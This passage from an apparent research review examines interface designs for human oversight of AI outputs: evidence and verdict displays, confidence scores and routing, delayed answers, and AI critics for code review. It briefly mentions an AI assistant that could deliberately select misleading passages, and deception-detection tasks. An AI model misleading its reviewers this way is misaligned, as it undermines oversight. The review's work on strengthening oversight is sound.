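The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose judges' accuracy in each kind of case stays as Jain and colleagues measured it, using the estimate of 45% for reasoning and a verdict where the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy would then change with the AI's accuracy as follows:

| | AI right 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67% | 69% | 70% |
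| Evidence | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Accepting every AI verdict | 60% | 75% | 90% |

Showing evidence gives the highest accuracy until the AI is right about 74% of the time. Showing reasoning and a verdict is best only between about 74% and 76%. Above that, judges would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict than if they used either display.

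This calculation is rough, because judges would probably do better on the easier sentences, which the AI also tends to get right. When the AI is right 90% of the time, reasoning and a verdict look better than evidence mainly because they get people to agree with the AI more often. Evidence is still the better display for catching the remaining errors.

### An earlier comparison of passages and explanations

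Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. In their study, 80 people each judged 20 claims using one of five displays. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify using Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations after reading the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search tool ranked most relevant. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

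| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | Not given |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the paragraphs (73%) and the explanation (74%), and the explanation saved them a minute and a half per claim. But when the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim.

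Adding the paragraphs didn't reliably fix this. People who saw both displays took slightly longer than those who saw only the paragraphs, but scored lower on claims the AI got wrong (43% compared with 54%). The gap is uncertain because each display was tested with only 16 people and about 70 judgments of those claims, though it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that judges relied too much on reasoning and a verdict even with the evidence on the same screen.

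Showing judges arguments for both answers reduced over-reliance, but they lost some of the benefit when the AI was right. They often had to choose between two plausible arguments, one of which might contain invented facts. Sometimes GPT-3.5 didn't follow its instructions and supported the same answer twice. In 27% of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people said both sides agreed. This agreement was a helpful clue, but judges wouldn't get it from a model that was better at arguing for false answers.

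Reasoning can also expose an error. In one explanation, the model rejected a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts showing that the claim was true. Such contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation, at 41%. Hiding the reasoning removes this clue, and the loss may matter more with a model that often contradicts itself.

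The quality of the evidence also depends on the search. The ten retrieved paragraphs contained everything needed to check a claim 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, both the AI's explanations and the people who read the paragraphs were less accurate. A judge who sees only evidence has to notice that something is missing, so the interface should make it easy to search further.

### Evidence beside a verdict

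*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanations. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty score. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

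People accepted the assistant's wrong verdicts 39% of the time when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when shown an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% when shown neither. These differences were not significant, so explanations didn't measurably increase over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, suggests that people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

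This doesn't show that a verdict is harmless when evidence is available, because every group saw the verdict. Participants also answered a different question, whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer. Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true, but in pilot sessions people read the documents and mostly ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output.

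People read less when they were given an explanation. In the group without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. In a longer study, people who skip documents could miss errors that they would find only by opening them.

Nearly everyone opened at least one document. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which people followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. Putting the text on the judging screen therefore seems worthwhile. The screen should also show where the text comes from. Warren and colleagues left out the sources to avoid bias, and some people guessed how reliable they were from the writing style or the presence of statistics.

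### Research after seeing the AI's answer

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues tested letting judges look for their own evidence, which might seem safer than having the AI choose it. The judges were 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, the constructed language from Study 1. For each question, they first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave new probabilities, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final ones. Judges knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

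Half the judges also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as judges who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the same research without any AI help also averaged 73%, but the researchers recruited them separately and the group is too small for a precise comparison.

In both groups, research made judges more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research did give them some useful information. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A judge may become more confident after confirming any part of the AI's argument, even one irrelevant to the answer.

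In one question, judges had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, which differed only in that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 sensibly suggested checking the meanings of these two words first. It then suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I" and the construction for "can only", but both translations contained these. Confirming them could make the AI look reliable without giving judges any reason to prefer its answer.

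Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might work. Software could prompt the model to explain how each possible result would favour one answer over the other, and drop questions whose results wouldn't.

Motivation may also matter. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions, and the disadvantage disappeared. But that wave had only 39 people, too few to show whether the changes were responsible.

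Even with 20 minutes per question, the judges in this experiment didn't beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI, so access to evidence may not undo the effect of seeing an answer first. The experiment doesn't directly test Jain and colleagues' display, because no group received the AI's evidence without its answer.

### Showing two answers or dividing the question

Another way to avoid a single verdict is to show the AI's two best answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini, along with a second method that gave judges only parts of a question. Their full set of 1,886 items covered expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI systems. They tested both methods on 191 items where the model was least confident, and the results below come from 122 of these.

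When judges saw two answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the improvement came when the model's main answer was right, with a gain of 17.4 points. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

Showing judges two suggested answers helped most when the suggestions made checking easier, for example by giving judges something specific to look for in a long text. It helped less on tedious tasks, where people took a suggestion as a shortcut. Judges also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. An interface that shows two answers should therefore randomize and record their order.

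In the second method, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them. The interface marked an answer green if its confidence was at least 80% and orange otherwise. Judges had to answer the orange subtasks themselves and could comment on the green ones. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

The final answers were right 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than judges without help. But the average hides large differences between tasks. This table compares majority votes:

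| Task | Items | Judges alone | AI alone | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| QuALITY stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

People and the model seem to have done better together than either did alone only on the factual questions, where they beat judges alone by just two items. On the QuALITY stories, delegation matched the score of the model alone. Xu and colleagues report that the software passed only 0.5% of the subtasks for these stories to people, so the improvement over judges alone probably came from the model.

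The failure on deception came from the subtasks the model produced. Judges were supposed to decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but if the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of them covered the assistant's behaviour, so judges had no chance to use what they had noticed. An interface that divides a question should keep the original question as a compulsory subtask and let the judge correct the final answer.

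### Choosing what to show

When an AI is often wrong and judges can understand its sources, the interface should show quotations and search results without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Quotations should appear on the judging screen with their sources and a way to see more context. If the AI is more accurate than judges are with any display, showing them its verdict adds little, and the designer can accept the verdict directly or send judges only the cases where they are more accurate than the AI.

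Showing an explanation with a verdict makes sense when saving time matters more than catching every error. It may also suit studies of products that already show both, since hiding the verdict would remove the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

The rule for showing evidence should hold under these conditions: the question has an answer that a few passages can support, the search usually finds those passages, and judges have enough time to read them and don't already know the AI's answer. The case for showing evidence is weaker with skilled or highly motivated judges, who may find the same material without help. It doesn't yet extend to an assistant that deliberately selects misleading passages, or to tasks such as detecting deception, where the judge has to interpret behaviour.

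Designers can check whether these conditions hold by running a pilot that randomly assigns judges to no help, evidence alone, or evidence with reasoning and a verdict. The pilot needs enough AI errors to measure harm, and experts should rate the evidence separately from the verdict. If evidence helps only when the verdict is also right, the designer should check the quality of the search before changing the screen.

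## Showing or hiding the model's confidence, and choosing when to show its answer

In Jain and colleagues' comparison of displays, people judged sentences on which the AI's confidence was low. A designer who has such a confidence score can show it to the people judging, or hide it and use it to choose which cases they judge. So far, showing the score has rarely made people more accurate, while using it to choose cases has raised accuracy. The designer also has to decide when to show the AI's answer, because people who see it immediately often accept it without much thought.

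### Three kinds of confidence

| Kind | How the software gets it | What a judge might see |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | It runs the model many times and counts how often the most common answer appears | "Confidence: 62%" |
| Written confidence | It asks the model to write a number or phrase with its answer | "80%" or "I'm fairly sure" |
| Word-level uncertainty | It reads the probability the model gave each word while writing | Darker red behind less probable words |

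Jain and colleagues used the first kind. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, threw out any output in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. Its share of the remaining outputs was the confidence. If all 50 outputs are usable and 31 are "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 31/50 = 62%. If only 40 are usable and 31 are "accurate", the confidence is 78%.

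A score like this is partly chance. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

so another 50 runs could easily give 55% or 69%. It also measures only consistency, so a model that always repeats the same mistake scores 100%.

Confidence that the model states in writing is easier to get, because it needs only one run and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the stated number as it does any other text, and the number may have little to do with how often the model is right.

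Word-level uncertainty comes from the probabilities of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of a word's tokens and converted the result with

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability).

For a word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this gives 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 40%. A high value may mean that the model was unsure of a fact, or that several words would have fitted equally well. A low value can also mislead, because once a model has written the wrong name, the words that follow may all be highly probable.

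### What a useful score needs

If a model writes "95%" beside answers that are right 60% of the time, a judge who believes the number will accept too many of them. Showing confidence can therefore help only if the score is calibrated, or if judges can learn how far off it is.

Calibrated confidence scores don't always help a judge decide which answers to check. Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 75%. Model B gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only model B's scores show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

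Researchers measure this difference with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With ties counted as half, model A's AUC is 0.5 and model B's is 0.82.

Real scores are often a little worse than model B's. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a score based on how much repeated answers vary in meaning. In an example it gives, using a well-calibrated score to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of the model's correct answers.

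It also matters when the software asks the model for its written confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models generally gave better confidence estimates after solving a problem than before. In mathematics, the AUC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. The gains were small for factual recall.

### What people infer when they see no score

Judges form an impression of the AI's reliability even when the screen shows no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared that impression with the model's own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they read the probability the model gave to each answer letter. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and read the probability it gave to "true". In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw only the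 question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the model's answer was right.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. Further experiments with 179 people varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

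People also trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, because no group used an interface where the phrases always matched the model's confidence.

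Matching the phrases helped people know when to doubt the model but left their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions unchanged, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### What people do with a displayed score

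Research on simpler AI systems gave some reason to think that showing confidence helps. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which numerical confidence improved people's performance and their sense of when to trust the AI, but adds that people can find the numbers hard to interpret and act on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also summarises 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations encouraged people to accept recommendations but did not improve performance more than confidence scores alone did.

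Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays on 192 people with no medical background, 48 in each group. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions after reading the same GPT-4o-mini responses, half of which were wrong. They could open links or search the web. One group saw a single written score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the response with uncertain words highlighted.

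| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

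Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web less and opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no score. The researchers suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence.

The researchers deliberately used scores from current methods, which are often overconfident, so better scores might still help. The displays also differed in how the software computed and drew the uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in results.

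A displayed score can also affect judges' confidence in themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), the accuracy of people who saw a model's answer and confidence rose from 62% to 70%, but their own confidence rose more, from 69% to 85%.

#### Phrases instead of numbers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested phrases that express uncertainty in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When the system began its answers with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on its wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

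Small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but people relied on the second far more often. If a model picks its own phrases, people may treat two answers with the same chance of being right very differently. An interface that uses phrases should take them from a short fixed list, with each phrase tied to a range of a tested score.

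#### Learning to correct a bad score

People can learn that an AI is overconfident if they find out when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, people watched moving dots, saw the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and judged from its confidence score whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help them. After each trial, they were told whether the AI was right.

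| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people had corrected for confidence scores that were consistently too high or too low. When the scores were reversed, 44% of people never learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers model the correction in log-odds. If the screen shows a confidence of c, the person believes the AI is right with probability v, where

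ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to the score. Before any feedback, the average values are b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a person reads a displayed 90% as 89%, 50% as 65%, and 10% as 29%. People therefore tend to give too little weight to low scores at first.

The task was unusually favourable because an ideal observer could have used the scores to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, far better than real scores allow, and because participants received feedback, which oversight studies often don't give. A designer who wants to display a score should at least include practice questions with known answers, using the same AI and the same kind of score as the main study.

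Practising with an AI's confidence score can also change how people judge without it afterwards. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then continued without it. Only people who had seen the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, not those who had seen well-calibrated ones, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. If the same judges in a study work first with a score and then without one, the score may therefore still affect their unassisted judgments.

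### Using the score without showing it

Confidence routing spares people from having to interpret the AI's confidence. The software accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to people. Jain and colleagues, who call this hybridization, set the threshold at 0.62. In the example with 50 usable outputs, the software accepts the AI's verdict on a sentence only if at least 32 verdicts match.

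| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI above the threshold, unassisted people below it | 89.3% |
| AI above the threshold, people with evidence below it | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences at or below the threshold, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain from routing is

share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases).

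Here the gain is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. If people had been right on only 55% of those sentences, routing would have lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Sending cases with low AI scores to people therefore helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases, which won't happen if both find the same cases hard.

With evidence, the majority vote on these sentences rose to 84.5%, though practice probably accounts for some of this. In a later wave, routing sentences to practised people who had no help reached 90.3%. Each vote also combined several people's ratings of a sentence, so the gain should be smaller in a study with one judge per case.

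Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure its success, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new data. A range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact choice. Future studies should still set the threshold on separate cases, and reset it when the AI or the judges improve.

#### Errors that never reach a person

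The AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set. About 111 were in the 280 sentences that were sent to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences above the threshold, where nobody could catch them.

Routing answers by the model's confidence score can fail completely if the score is unreliable. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes a model that reported a confidence of nearly 100 even on factual questions it got wrong. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 80 to a person would have missed all of those mistakes. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns against using a model's raw confidence as a cut-off, after finding that this could distort later statistical results.

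A study can estimate how many errors go unreviewed by also sending people a random sample of the cases above the threshold. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 8 in every 100 of those cases would contain a mistake. Mixing them in without a label also helps hide the AI's confidence, because judges who know they receive only doubtful cases can guess that the AI was unsure, even when the interface hides the score.

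Routing may also make the work more bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had experts check an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases. The evidence comes from four small workshops, which did not test whether such approaches caught more errors.

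### Why people accept answers without checking

Over-reliance can be a reasonable response to the time that checking takes. Suppose a judge earns $1 for each correct answer and values their time at 20 cents a minute. The AI is right 80% of the time, and checking its answer would raise the judge's accuracy to 95%. Checking then earns the judge an extra 15 cents per answer on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 45 seconds.

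Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in 2023 in five studies with 731 people. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This may help explain why explanations have mixed results, because a long argument saves the judge no effort if checking it is as hard as answering the original question.

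By the same reasoning, a good confidence score could help judges spend their time on the doubtful cases. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right, checking can gain the judge at most 5 cents, but at 60% it can gain up to 40. An overconfident score steers judges away from some of the cases that most need checking, because it makes checking look less worthwhile than it is.

A designer can make the model's answers easier to check, for example by putting the relevant passage on the same screen, or pay judges more for correct answers. The designer can also get judges to think about the question before they see the model's answer.

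### Delaying the AI's answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick, automatic decisions. Researchers call these interventions cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them on judging screens:

- **Commit first.** People answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
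- **On demand.** People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two comparison groups saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI. The table combines designs of the same type and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

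| | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Delayed suggestion | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Delaying the suggestion reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The delay also didn't raise overall accuracy, which stayed well below the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the AI. The study found no significant differences among the three delays, or between the immediate displays with and without a confidence score.

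Buçinca and colleagues explain the result by the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis. The effort needed to check a suggestion may also help explain the result for the commit-first design. People have already worked out their own answer when the suggestion appears, so comparing the two takes little extra effort.

The benefit doesn't always carry over to other tasks. AI Watchdog cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding mental work. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, such people did get better at choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

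#### The costs of a delay

A 30-second delay on each of 40 cases adds 20 minutes, which a study could instead use for more cases or more judges. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study also rated the delayed designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so high user ratings are weak evidence that a screen supports good oversight.

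Having people answer first creates another problem, because they may stick to that answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. The explanation then increased their confidence without improving their accuracy.

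When the AI disagreed with participants, each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut their odds of switching by about 42%. Some of this reluctance may be sensible, since people are often more confident when they are right. But their final accuracy was so far below the AI's that many must have rejected good advice. A screen that makes judges commit to an answer first is therefore better suited to studies where the main danger is wrong advice than to studies where the AI is usually right and judges know little.

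Since the meal study found no clear winner among the three delays, a designer can choose between them by what each one records. Having judges commit to an answer before they see the advice gives researchers the initial answer they need to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Making judges wait for the advice leaves no record of what they thought before it appeared. An on-demand button records who wanted help, but people probably click it more often on hard questions, so comparing answers given with and without a click won't show whether the advice helped. For a fair comparison, researchers can compare everyone who had the button with a randomly assigned group who didn't have it.

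## Presenting code, critiques and long agent runs for review

In most of the studies so far, the judge dealt with one question, one sentence or a fairly short transcript. But a program can have thousands of lines, and an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as browsing websites or editing files, may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. No judge can read all of this closely, so the interface largely determines which parts get attention. It can mark suspicious passages, summarize what the agent did, or pause the agent until the judge gives permission to continue.

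### How a critique display works

A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. In a critique display, a model called the critic writes the comments and the judge decides what to do with them:

1. The judge sees a question and an answer, which may be a program or a summary of a long text.
2. The critic picks out a passage of the answer and explains what is wrong with it, then does the same for other passages.
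3. The screen shows each comment with the passage it refers to.
4. The judge keeps, edits or deletes each comment and adds any flaws the critic missed.
5. The judge rates the whole answer.

The judge spends less time searching for flaws and more time checking the ones the critic reports. This should help if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which judges read summaries that answered questions about stories and articles, and listed as many flaws as they could. Half the time they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. Judges could click a "use" button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of the critiques they used.

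For some of the summaries, the researchers asked the writers to hide a flaw. These writers later checked whether judges had found the flaw and whether the other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | No help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid critiques, shown in the last row, hardly changed, so most of the increase in listed flaws seems real rather than a result of judges accepting whatever the model wrote. Still, more than half of the judges with help missed the planted flaw.

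Saunders and colleagues also varied the number of critiques in an earlier experiment. Judges found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in all three conditions. Highlighting a quotation that the model chose to support a critique saved a little under a minute but didn't help judges find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretch of words the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time, so a designer may not need a model to choose the quotation.

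### Critics for code, and the bugs they invent

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that the correct answers were known. The contractors also ran an existing critic on each bug and were asked to make sure that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

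Contractors then reviewed code alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. They had a median of five years of Python experience, and reviews took a median of about 50 minutes. Other contractors scored the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
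| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors found more problems with CriticGPT's help than alone, and they improved its critiques mainly by removing false or trivial comments. Both effects are useful, but they give little sign that people found serious bugs CriticGPT had missed. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. McAleese and colleagues think people working alone did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the Python library being used.

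A critic that reports more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to invent one. The researchers controlled this with a single setting. For each answer, the software generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λk,

where r is a second model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, k is the number of passages it marks, and λ is a number the designer chooses. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would help human judges most.

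Both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so they can't show how often an invented bug leads someone to reject code that works. An oversight study should include some bug-free programs to measure this.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When a second person reviewed one of these answers with a critique that reported a problem, they agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

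The programs in these experiments were short. McAleese and colleagues did not test projects with several files, or bugs spread over many lines, where a comment on one passage may not fully explain the problem.

### What reviewers miss outside the comments

The main danger of a critique display may be that judges assume code without a comment is fine. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, in which 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers planted flaws in each program and asked each developer to review three different programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted flaw. They presented this last review as the work of software too.

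| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers who started from them added few of the rest. Their final reviews listed more issues than reviews written without help, but the extra ones were mostly minor. For one program, GPT-4's review didn't mention that a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

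Neither kind of help saved time. Even developers with the complete review had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better critic would therefore catch more bugs but might not make reviews faster.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, much like the commit-first design in the previous section, but they did not test this. A researcher could test it by planting two sets of flaws, making sure the automated review mentions only one set, and scoring the two sets separately. Scores on the mentioned flaws would measure how well people check the automated comments, and scores on the others would show whether they still search for flaws themselves.

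### Automated comments in everyday code review

Later studies of working software teams suggest that developers ignore many automated comments. According to *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), developers changed their code after 60% of valid human comments, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. They acted more often on short comments that contained code and referred to a particular block of changed lines than on comments about the change as a whole. Whether a developer acts on a comment is only a rough measure of its value, but this finding is some evidence for attaching comments to specific passages.

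Extra material on the screen also takes time to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomized trials at Meta of a tool that suggests code to resolve a reviewer's comment. When the tool showed its suggestions to reviewers as well as to the code's author, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the suggestions on reviewers' screens and found no significant slowdown. These trials measured time, so they don't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer bugs.

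False alarms can also make people stop reading. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described missing real issues because "you start ignoring the feedback". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. The AI users reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than the others did. AI may not have caused the difficulty, since people with too much to review have more reason to use it.

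### Reviewing an agent's finished run

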